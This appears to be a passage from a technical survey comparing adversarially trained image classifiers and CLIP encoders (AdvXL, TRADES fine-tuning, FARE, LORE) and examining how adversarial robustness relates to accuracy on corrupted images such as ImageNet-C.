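The robust networks in ARES-Bench had at most about 200 million parameters, and their adversarial training used the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. If too little data or capacity causes the tradeoff, it should fade at a much larger scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained transformers of up to a billion parameters on more than a billion images and raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11 points. But they published no results on corrupted images, and neither did the two earlier studies that worked out how to train robust transformers on ImageNet. The most controlled evidence on corruptions comes from much smaller networks.

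### Recipes for robust transformers

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) scaled adversarial training from small problems to ImageNet and reported robustness to single-step attacks. Transformers came later and did badly at first. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) adversarially trained a small XCiT with the usual transformer recipe. It reached 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while a ResNet-50 of similar size reached 35.5%.

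The usual recipe relies on heavy augmentation: Mixup, RandAugment, random erasing and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. In tests of all sixteen combinations of these four on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the most robust networks used none of them, or only random erasing. The final "light" recipe keeps random cropping, flipping and colour changes, raises the perturbation budget gradually over the first ten epochs, and uses ten times the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights). On full ImageNet-1K, the gradual budget added 0.7 points of robust accuracy, the lighter augmentation 9.4 and the weight decay 3.0, bringing robust accuracy to 41.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.3%.

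Part of the gain comes from the attack used in training. To save computation, the team used a single-step attack, which makes the network robust only if one step comes close to the strongest attack available. They compared the loss after one step with the loss after 200. Under the usual recipe, the one-step loss was much lower, so the network trained on weak examples. Under the light recipe, the two losses were much closer.

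Debenedetti and colleagues also trained three sizes of XCiT without attacks, which shows how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. From smallest to largest, the standard versions reached 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%, and the robust ones 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8%. The gap was about 8 points for the smallest network and about 9 for the largest, which has four times as many parameters.

The paper and its appendices report no test on ImageNet-C. However, these networks appear to be the robust XCiTs that ARES-Bench took from RobustBench, where they had corruption gaps of 18 to 22 points. Some of that gap may come from missing augmentation rather than from the attack. Standard XCiTs train with heavy augmentation, which tends to help on corrupted images, but the robust ones trained without it.

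Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, kept the heavy augmentation by starting from a network that had already completed standard training on ImageNet-1K. A ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed to train from random weights but trained well from this starting point. The table shows how each step affected the clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy (at 4/255) of two small networks, in per cent.

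| Training scheme, each row adding to the last | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.2 | 37.6 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| Start from a standard-trained network | 69.1 | 42.2 | 71.2 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 69.1 | 47.5 | 69.9 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs | 72.7 | 49.5 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

Both networks in the table also have a convolutional stem. The stem is the first part of a network and turns pixels into features. In a plain ViT, it converts each 16-by-16-pixel patch separately, and in ConvNeXt each 4-by-4 patch. A convolutional stem instead applies small overlapping filters in several layers, each halving the resolution, until it reaches the same grid. This adds 0.1% to the parameters of ConvNeXt-T and 3.3% to those of ViT-S.

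With the basic recipe, the new stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by only half a point under the ℓ∞ attack it had trained on. Accuracy rose much more under attacks it had not trained on, from 28.9% to 40.2% for ℓ2 attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% for ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes. Singh and colleagues leave the cause as an open question. Among their larger models, ConvNeXt-B was slightly better than ViT-B under ℓ∞ attacks (56.1% against 54.7%), but ViT-B was clearly better under ℓ2 attacks (56.3% against 49.1%) and ℓ1 attacks (32.1% against 23.3%).

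They also tried starting from weights pretrained with standard training on ImageNet-21K. Robust accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.2 points, so more images in standard pretraining gave these networks no extra robustness. The study's "unseen" attacks are all norm-bounded, and its main text and appendices contain no corruption results.

### Cheap early training, expensive late training

Wang and colleagues call their method AdvXL. Its largest network, ViT-g/14, has about one billion parameters. Besides ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K, they used LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web, and DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned images filtered from 12.8 billion candidates.

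Ordinary adversarial training at this scale would have needed about 250 times the computation of the best earlier models. AdvXL reduced this to about 12 times by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses small images and a weak attack. An image of 112 by 112 pixels contains 49 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, compared with 196 at the usual 224 by 224, so each pass through the transformer takes about a quarter of the computation. The attack uses one PGD step instead of three, which halves the number of passes. The short second stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks.

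The team tested these choices on ViT-B, using ImageNet-1K and a 20-step PGD attack. First-stage training on small images cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding a random three quarters of the patches saved as much computation but gave only 46.5% robust accuracy, probably because shrinking an image preserves more of its content. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage made no difference, with robust accuracy at 52.5% in both cases. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

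### Captions in place of labels

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the usual training objective does not apply to them. AdvXL uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that learns to match images with their captions. The text encoder turns each caption into a vector and stays fixed. The image network, which is the one under adversarial training, learns to produce a similar vector for the matching image. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is

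$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau}}\right]$$

where $h^I_i$ and $h^T_i$ are the vectors of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The first term is small when a caption fits its own image better than the other images in the batch, and the second when an image fits its own caption better than the other captions. The attacker maximises this loss, so the objective is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, with "the right caption" in place of "the right class". The size of the text encoder hardly mattered. Three sizes gave robust accuracies of 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3%.

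### What grew with scale

The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. All the models also trained on ImageNet-1K. "Samples" counts the images shown in the first stage, including repeats.

| Network | Added dataset | Samples | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
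| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Only one comparison isolates the effect of the number of different images. For ViT-L at 256 million samples, adding ImageNet-21K raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4. Increasing model size also helped more with the larger dataset. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. This is consistent with larger networks needing more images, although the two ViT-H runs also differed in training length and image size. The last two rows change several things at once, so they don't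 show how much of the gain comes from data alone.

The results favour transformers at large scale, but they include only one pair of networks at each scale. On ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points under PGD, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points.

Together with the ImageNet-21K result of Singh and colleagues, these numbers suggest that extra images improve adversarial robustness when the network trains on adversarially perturbed versions of them. Standard pretraining on the extra images seems to help little if the network is then fully adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K.

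### Gains under attacks not used in training

To compare with earlier work, Wang and colleagues trained their largest models briefly on 336-pixel images and ran AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 test images. The attack budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. All the models had trained on ℓ∞ attacks only.

| Network | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) |
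|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L from the ARES-Bench team | 78.9 | 59.6 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, tested at 224 pixels | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| The same network tested at 320 pixels | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

ViT-g beat the best earlier results by 11.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1. The ℓ∞ baseline is Swin-L, which scored 59.6% here but 62.3% in ARES-Bench because the test images differ. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 baseline is the ConvNeXt-L tested at 320 pixels. ViT-g has far more parameters than ViT-H, but it was only 1.2 points more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and no more accurate on clean images.

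In the ConvNeXt-L rows, the same weights gained 9 points under ℓ2 and nearly 12 under ℓ1 when the test images grew from 224 to 320 pixels. For ℓ2, Singh and colleagues explain that a larger image spreads a fixed budget over more pixels, which shrinks the average change per pixel by a third between 224 and 336 pixels. AdvXL's final image size is close to the baseline's, so the comparison is roughly fair in this respect. But the 14-point gain probably slightly overstates the improvement, because Singh and colleagues' smaller ViT-B had already reached 56.3% under ℓ2 attacks at 224 pixels, where the attack is stronger.

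Even so, scale clearly improved robustness to types of attack not used in training. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each colour value by at most 4/255, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 2 lets the attacker turn four values from black to white, and an ℓ1 budget of 75 allows 75 such changes. If ViT-g had only become better at resisting the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained on, its accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks should not have risen as much as it did.

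Corruptions change an image much more than the ℓ2 budget allows. If fog brightens every colour value in a 224×224 image by 0.2, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 78, or 39 times the budget. Robustness to small changes of a kind not seen in training is therefore weak evidence of robustness to changes this large.

### The missing corruption scores

The AdvXL paper reports clean accuracy and accuracy under norm-bounded attacks, but no results on ImageNet-C or any other set of corrupted images. A rough estimate for ViT-g depends on how much of its clean accuracy it keeps under corruption. The pretrained ConvNeXt-L in ARES-Bench, which had only standard training, scores about 71% on corrupted images, or about 82% of its clean accuracy. If ViT-g kept the same share, it would score about 68%, and the tradeoff would have nearly vanished relative to that model. If it kept 62%, the average for the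 eleven adversarially trained models in *Beyond Accuracy*, it would score about 52%, almost 19 points below the ConvNeXt-L.

A score of 68% would still not show whether there is a corruption gap, because the paper includes no standard-trained ViT-g, which would also benefit from a billion images. At the rate that Zimmerli and colleagues found, a thousandfold increase in training data would reduce failures on altered images by about 9 points, before counting the effect of a larger network. The missing comparison also leaves it unknown how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses at this scale, although 83.9% is high for a robust model.

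### Twenty architectures under one recipe

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind ARES-Bench, compared standard and adversarial training on small networks in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained twenty architectures on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255, then tested both versions on CIFAR-10-C. Both used the same augmentation, optimiser and 100 epochs, which avoids the unequal recipes that complicate the ARES-Bench comparison.

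The table gives percentages for seven of the twenty. "All attacks" is the share of clean test images that the robust version classifies correctly under every ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attack in the study. The paper labels the corruption score 1 − mCE, but the values look like plain accuracies.

| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, robust | Corruption gap | All attacks |
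|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 95.6 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| WideResNet | 96.5 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 2.4 | 20.9 |
| ViT | 86.7 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 71.9 | 5.2 | 29.2 |
| Swin | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 71.4 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| CoAtNet | 90.7 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 70.3 | 9.6 | 32.2 |
| PVTv2 | 88.3 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 69.1 | 10.7 | 33.5 |
| MLP-Mixer | 83.4 | 62.9 | 70.7 | 57.1 | 13.6 | 27.4 |

On CIFAR-10, all twenty networks lost corruption accuracy, by 7.3 points on average. The four ResNet-type networks lost 2 to 3 points each, while most transformers lost between 5 and 11, so moving to a transformer made the tradeoff worse. This may be because transformers have a weak inductive bias, which matters most on small datasets. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, CoAtNet and another hybrid of convolution and attention were more accurate than the convolutional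 networks on clean and corrupted images. Liu, Tang and colleagues say it is "still ambiguous" which architecture handles corruptions better after adversarial training.

In all twenty networks, clean accuracy fell by more than corruption accuracy did. The robust versions keep 89% to 91% of their clean accuracy under corruption, and each keeps a larger share than its standard counterpart. On this dataset, the corruption gap therefore comes from lower clean accuracy, with no sign of extra fragility. This agrees with Kireev and colleagues' explanation of their CIFAR-10 results, but the robust ConvNeXt-L did show extra fragility on ImageNet.

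In the last column, PVTv2 and CoAtNet, the best networks against the full set of attacks, have two of the larger corruption gaps, while ResNet, third from the bottom against attacks, has the smallest. Across all twenty robust networks, the rank correlation between accuracy under all attacks and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is about −0.3, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few networks. Nothing here suggests that a network that generalises well to new norm-bounded attacks will also do well on corrupted images, so AdvXL's gains under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are poor evidence about its corruption accuracy.

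The study also offers a theoretical reason to expect more data to help against attacks. It builds on a bound for how far a linear classifier's performance under attack can fall between training and test images. Adversarial training adds a term to the bound that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\Theta\,d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $d$ the number of input values, $n$ the number of training images, and $\Theta$ a limit on the size of the weights in the ℓp norm. The term shrinks as $n$ grows. When $p = 1$, which favours weights that are mostly near zero, it no longer depends on $d$. The team found that attention layers have more weights near zero than convolutional layers and proposed this as the transformers' advantage. But when they pushed a ResNet towards such weights with a penalty, its accuracy under all attacks rose by only about 2 points,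 while the best transformers lead it by nearly 20. Sparse weights can therefore explain only a small part of the difference, and the bound covers norm-bounded attacks, not fog or blur.

### Corruption results from other robust transformers

Some studies have tested ordinary-sized, adversarially trained transformers on ImageNet-C, using training methods other than AdvXL's. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on adversarial changes to a coded version of the image instead of to its pixels. This raised a ViT's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 57.2% to 65.2% and improved it on all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 rose only from 39.2% to 41.1%, and its accuracy on fog and contrast fell. Adversarial training can therefore make a transformer more robust to corruptions, but this method differs from the ℓ∞ training in AdvXL. *Joint rotational invariance and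 adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) reports that an adversarially trained CrossViT, a transformer that processes the image at two patch sizes, was not especially robust on ImageNet-C, although the team had expected it to be because it matched recordings from the visual cortex unusually well.

More recent work often starts from pretrained networks, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines how architecture, pretraining and optimisation affect the result. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the term "adversarial training" for training a ViT-B on blurred or noisy images, without searching for the worst case. That network, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, became better at handling the type of corruption it had trained on, but training on blur brought almost no gain on noise, and vice versa.

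## Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained models

Few research groups have the compute for adversarial training on a billion images. Adversarial fine-tuning needs less compute because it starts from a network that has already finished standard pretraining on a large dataset and trains it further on attacked images, usually from a smaller dataset. The pretrained network often handles corruptions well before fine-tuning. In ARES-Bench, the pretrained ConvNeXt-L has a corruption score of 63.7, about 20 points above that of the best adversarially trained model.

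It is hard to tell how much of that strength survives fine-tuning, because the largest study of fine-tuning has no standard-trained baseline and the fine-tuning runs in ARES-Bench have no corruption scores. In the most direct before-and-after comparison, on CLIP image encoders, the loss was substantial with the usual method and much smaller with a method that keeps the network close to its starting point.

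### Forty pretrained networks on six small datasets

The largest study, *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, fine-tuned each of 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, which cover everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images. The datasets have between 1,020 and 6,922 training images, and the networks have 5 to 90 million parameters. Twenty of the networks had ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-22K (also called ImageNet-21K), and five had adversarial pretraining. The other 15 had learned from captions, without labels, or from several datasets in turn.

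The team used three protocols: fine-tuning all the weights for 50 epochs, fine-tuning them for 5 epochs, and linear probing, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a new final layer. Using these protocols with two loss functions, they produced 1,440 fine-tuned networks. Training used only ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. They tested each network on clean images, on common corruptions, and under AutoAttack with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

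One loss was the classic adversarial objective, which trains on attacked images alone. The other was TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in their 2019 paper on the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, $x'$ is the attacked version of image $x$, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The KL divergence measures how far the attack shifts the probabilities, and is zero if they stay the same. The constant $\beta$ sets how much stability under attack counts relative to accuracy on the clean image.

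Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. The classic loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, regardless of the network's prediction on the clean image. With $\beta = 1$, the value used in the study, the TRADES loss is 0.33, the sum of 0.105 for the clean image and 0.226 for the shift in the prediction under attack. Lowering the TRADES loss therefore requires good performance on clean images, which should also help on corrupted ones.

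TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. The best combination, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K and fine-tuned with TRADES for 50 epochs, averaged 66% accuracy over the five test conditions and six datasets. The best network after 5 epochs averaged 26%, and the best linear probe averaged 30%. On the object and satellite datasets, the best networks exceeded 80% in all five conditions.

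The study includes seven versions of ConvNeXt-B that differ in pretraining. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent after 50 epochs, calculated from the paper's total scores.

| Pretraining of ConvNeXt-B | TRADES | Classic loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22K, with labels | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| 2 billion web images with captions | 64.7 | 51.4 |
| Web images chosen for visual appeal, with captions | 60.8 | 48.4 |
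| ImageNet-22K, then ImageNet-1K | 56.7 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, adversarial | 55.4 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet-1K, with labels | 54.7 | 48.0 |
| Web captions, then ImageNet-12K and 1K | 48.8 | 32.5 |

With TRADES, pretraining on ImageNet-22K instead of ImageNet-1K added 11 points. Singh and colleagues gained almost nothing from ImageNet-21K weights, but they then trained adversarially on 1.28 million images. A network fine-tuned on a few thousand images can't learn much from them, so more of what it knows must come from pretraining. The amount of data doesn't explain everything, though, because the network in the last row also began with web-scale pretraining and did worst.

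These averages are weak evidence about corruption robustness because corruptions are only one of the five conditions they combine. The paper's tables don't report the conditions individually, but the team released the separate measurements with its code. The corruption test is fairly light. It uses only severity 3 out of 5 and applies a single corruption to each test image, so each type gets roughly 80 images per dataset. Neither of the paper's two lists of corruptions includes fog. The training images also had random changes in brightness and contrast, which are among the test corruptions.

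### Convolution, attention and the returns to size

Convolutional networks came first on all six datasets. Among the large networks, convolutional ones and hybrids of convolution and attention had higher Borda scores on average than attention-based ones. The score compares 80 combinations of network and loss on 30 pairs of dataset and condition, and a combination earns one point each time it beats another on one of those pairs. The winner scored 2,281 out of a possible 2,370.

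However, the groups differ in more than their use of convolution or attention. Every large convolutional network in the study is a ConvNeXt-B, whereas most of the large attention-based ones are plain ViT-Bs, which did badly. The Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K and then ImageNet-1K is a fairer match for the ConvNeXt-B with the same pretraining. With TRADES, the Swin-B has a Borda score of 1,990 and the ConvNeXt-B 2,001, but the Swin-B has the higher average accuracy, 60.2% against 56.7%. In ARES-Bench, too, the robust Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B were about equal. Attention itself doesn't seem to be a handicap.

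The team also found that robust pretraining gained little from scale. From medium networks (25 to 30 million parameters) to large ones (80 to 90 million), the average Borda score rose by 12% with robust pretraining and 43% with supervised pretraining. Each percentage is the difference between the medium and large scores divided by their mean. The team's explanation is that medium networks with robust pretraining already do well, which leaves less room to improve.

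The low average gain from larger models comes mainly from one weak ViT-B, so it is poor evidence that accuracy stops improving with model size under robust pretraining. With TRADES and robust pretraining, average accuracy rose from 49.0% for ConvNeXt-T to 55.4% for ConvNeXt-B, but fell from 44.0% for a small plain transformer to 30.9% for ViT-B. ConvNeXt's gain of 6.4 points was larger than the 2.7 points it gained from the same increase in size with ordinary ImageNet-1K pretraining.

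Robust pretraining was most useful when fine-tuning was limited. Networks with robust pretraining took the top three places after 5 epochs of fine-tuning and in linear probing, but the best of them ranked only ninth after 50 epochs. The study included no small networks with robust pretraining because none were available.

### What the correlation between conditions can show

The study's main evidence on whether different kinds of robustness go together is the mean absolute correlation (MAC). For one dataset and one group of fine-tuned networks, it is

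$$\mathrm{MAC} = \frac{1}{|\tau|\,(|\tau|-1)}\sum_{l\neq k}|C_{l,k}|$$

where $\tau$ is the set of five test conditions and $C_{l,k}$ is the rank correlation between the networks' accuracies under conditions $l$ and $k$. The team then averages over the six datasets. The result is 0.85 for large networks, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.61 for small ones. It is 0.87 for hybrids, 0.82 for attention-based networks and 0.74 for convolutional ones. The team takes a high value to mean that robustness generalises more uniformly across types of perturbation.

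This reading is unsafe because MAC uses the absolute value of each correlation. Suppose one group of four networks ranks in the same order under ℓ∞ attack as under corruption, for a correlation of +1, and another group ranks in the opposite order, for a correlation of −1. The first group has no tradeoff and the second has a perfect one, yet both contribute the same amount to MAC.

Most of the real correlations are probably positive, because average accuracy after 50 epochs ranges from 9% to 66%, and a network whose fine-tuning largely failed will do badly in every condition. A range this wide would produce positive correlations even if networks of similar quality traded one kind of robustness for another. The study also reports that clean accuracy correlates most strongly with corruption accuracy and least with accuracy under ℓ1 attack, which fits the earlier evidence that corruption accuracy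 largely follows clean accuracy.

The value for small networks is also uncertain, because that group has only 14 data points, from seven networks under two losses. Its MAC ranges from 0.47 on the pet images to 0.91 on the everyday objects. With so few points, five unrelated conditions would still give a MAC of about 0.2, because absolute values can't cancel out.

The study's more basic limit is that it includes only adversarially fine-tuned networks. Its results help in choosing a pretrained network for adversarial fine-tuning, but they don't measure the corruption gap.

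### Forgetting during long adversarial training

In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared pretrained and random starting weights under the same adversarial training, but reported accuracy only on clean and attacked images, not corrupted ones. The pretrained weights came from supervised training on ImageNet-21K, SimMIM (which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image), and CLIP's image encoder.

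| Network | Starting weights | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | random | 76.6 | 57.3 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 77.5 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | random | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0 | 42.8 |

The differences among the Swin-B runs are too small to interpret with 1,000 test images. Starting from ImageNet-21K weights mainly saved time, since by epoch 100 the network was about as robust as one trained from scratch. Its clean accuracy fell at the start of adversarial training and only partly recovered, which Liu and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. The pretrained Swin-B had 85.1% clean accuracy before adversarial training, 8.5 points above the network that started from random weights, but it ended less than one point ahead.

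If corruption accuracy follows clean accuracy, most of the pretrained network's advantage on corruptions probably disappeared too. The robust Swin-L is 17.9 points behind its pretrained version on corruptions, which supports this if the robust model also started from ImageNet-21K weights.

Starting from CLIP's weights gave clearly worse results than starting from random ones. Liu and colleagues infer from the training curves that training was rebuilding the network. They argue that CLIP's image encoder learned from text, so it must change to suit adversarial training once it is separated from the text encoder. The training setup is at least as likely a cause, because the team changed only the starting weights and kept settings it had chosen for Swin networks trained from scratch. Later work that fine-tuned CLIP more gently got much better results.

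Ngnawe, Heuillet and Sahoo (2026), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, describe a related failure they call suboptimal transfer, in which adversarial fine-tuning makes poor use of a pretrained network that is not yet robust. Changing the perturbation budget on a schedule during training prevented this failure and consistently improved robustness across six pretrained models and five datasets. Debenedetti and colleagues had also seen gains from raising the budget gradually when training from scratch. Some of the performance lost in fine-tuning therefore comes from the training procedure and could be avoided.

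### Robust CLIP encoders

CLIP, whose text encoder AdvXL used, can also do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without training on the classes in question. The text encoder turns a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" into a vector for each class, and the image encoder $\phi$ turns the picture into a vector. CLIP then picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's, meaning the smallest angle to it. CLIP is accurate on many kinds of images but has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks.

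TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked ImageNet images, using the usual cross-entropy loss with the cosine similarities as scores. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) identifies two problems with this method. First, it fits the encoder to the text vectors of ImageNet's classes, which can distort the encoder's output for any other class. Second, cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so the length can drift, which harms language models that take CLIP's image vectors as input.

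Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the vector of the attacked image close to the one that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gave to the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The clean image is itself one of the allowed versions $z$, so a small loss also keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to the original. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if two image vectors are close, their cosine similarities to any text are also close, so fine-tuning should preserve zero-shot accuracy. Two epochs on ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

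The table gives results in per cent for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP encoder. The number after each method is the perturbation budget used in training, in 255ths. The attack column uses only the first two attacks of AutoAttack, at 4/255, so the full set might give slightly lower values.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Mean of 13 other datasets, clean | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
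| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 37.3 |
| FARE, 2 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 16.6 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 74.3 | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| FARE, 4 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 |

TeCoA at 2/255 raised accuracy on ImageNet, where it had trained with labels, but lowered it by an average of 13 points on other datasets. FARE at the same budget lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 6 points, but was much less accurate under the stronger attack.

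The gain from adversarial training on ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) and on sketches depended on a weak starting point, much like ViT-B's gain on corruptions. In ARES-Bench, adversarial training raised ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on both test sets, which seemed to be a benefit of relying more on shape. But the robust version scores 59.4% on ImageNet-R and 45.1% on sketches, below the 64.2% and 49.9% of the ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K. CLIP is also far more accurate on both test sets before adversarial fine-tuning, which lowered its accuracy in nearly every case.

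FARE's proof about cosine similarity applies only to images on which the fine-tuned encoder's output is close to the original encoder's. The training loss enforces this for ImageNet photographs and their attacked versions, but not for corrupted images, such as foggy or blurred ones.

### CLIP on ImageNet-C before and after

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, ran the missing test on ImageNet-C, using a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, and a budget of 2/255. They compared the original encoder with versions fine-tuned by FARE and by their own method, LORE. FARE's accuracy under corruption dropped substantially. LORE held up much better and beat the original CLIP on some corruptions, including JPEG compression. The paper shows these results in a chart and its main text describes them only in words, so the clean accuracies are the best guide to the size of the effects.

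LORE uses the same adversarial loss as FARE but adds a constraint on clean images:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The constant $\rho$ limits how far the encoder's output on a clean image may move, relative to its original length. A small second network gives each image a penalty weight, which grows when the output moves past this limit and shrinks when it stays below it. Training alternates between five updates of the encoder and one update of the penalty network.

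The constraint guarantees that no cosine similarity changes by more than $2\sqrt{\rho}$. For this encoder, $\rho = 0.1$ and the bound is 0.63, which is too loose to guarantee any particular accuracy, so the evidence that LORE preserves the original encoder is empirical.

| ViT-B/32 encoder | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
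| FARE, 2 | 52.9 | 60.4 | 19.3 |
| LORE, 2 | 55.7 | 63.4 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4 | 42.6 | 49.3 | 24.1 |
| LORE, 4 | 50.1 | 55.1 | 32.6 |

LORE is more accurate than FARE at both budgets, on clean images and under attack, so FARE's extra loss of clean accuracy was not necessary for robustness. Khodabandeh and colleagues trace this extra loss to the start of training, when the encoder's output on clean images moves abruptly away from the original model's and clean accuracy collapses, most severely at large budgets. This resembles the forgetting in ARES-Bench, and it suggests that part of the corruption robustness lost in fine-tuning is an avoidable result of the optimisation. The rest may be inherent in the objective, since even LORE loses 4 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 and nearly 10 at 4/255.

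The ImageNet-C comparison covers one small encoder at half the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255, so it may understate the damage at the full budget. It also doesn't include a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet for the same two epochs without attacks, so some of the drop could in principle come from fine-tuning itself, although FARE's loss would be zero from the start without attacks.

Other studies of robust CLIP encoders report mixed effects from fine-tuning. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes the image encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes, such as added random noise. This may help with mild noise but also removes detail that the original encoder could use. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), robust encoders were better than the originals at judging which of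 two pictures is more similar to a third, even without an attack. The paper notes that this is unusual because adversarial training mostly lowers performance on clean inputs. Some newer methods return to text, such as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which proposes guiding adversarial fine-tuning with higher-quality text to achieve better zero-shot robustness than TeCoA's class names allow.

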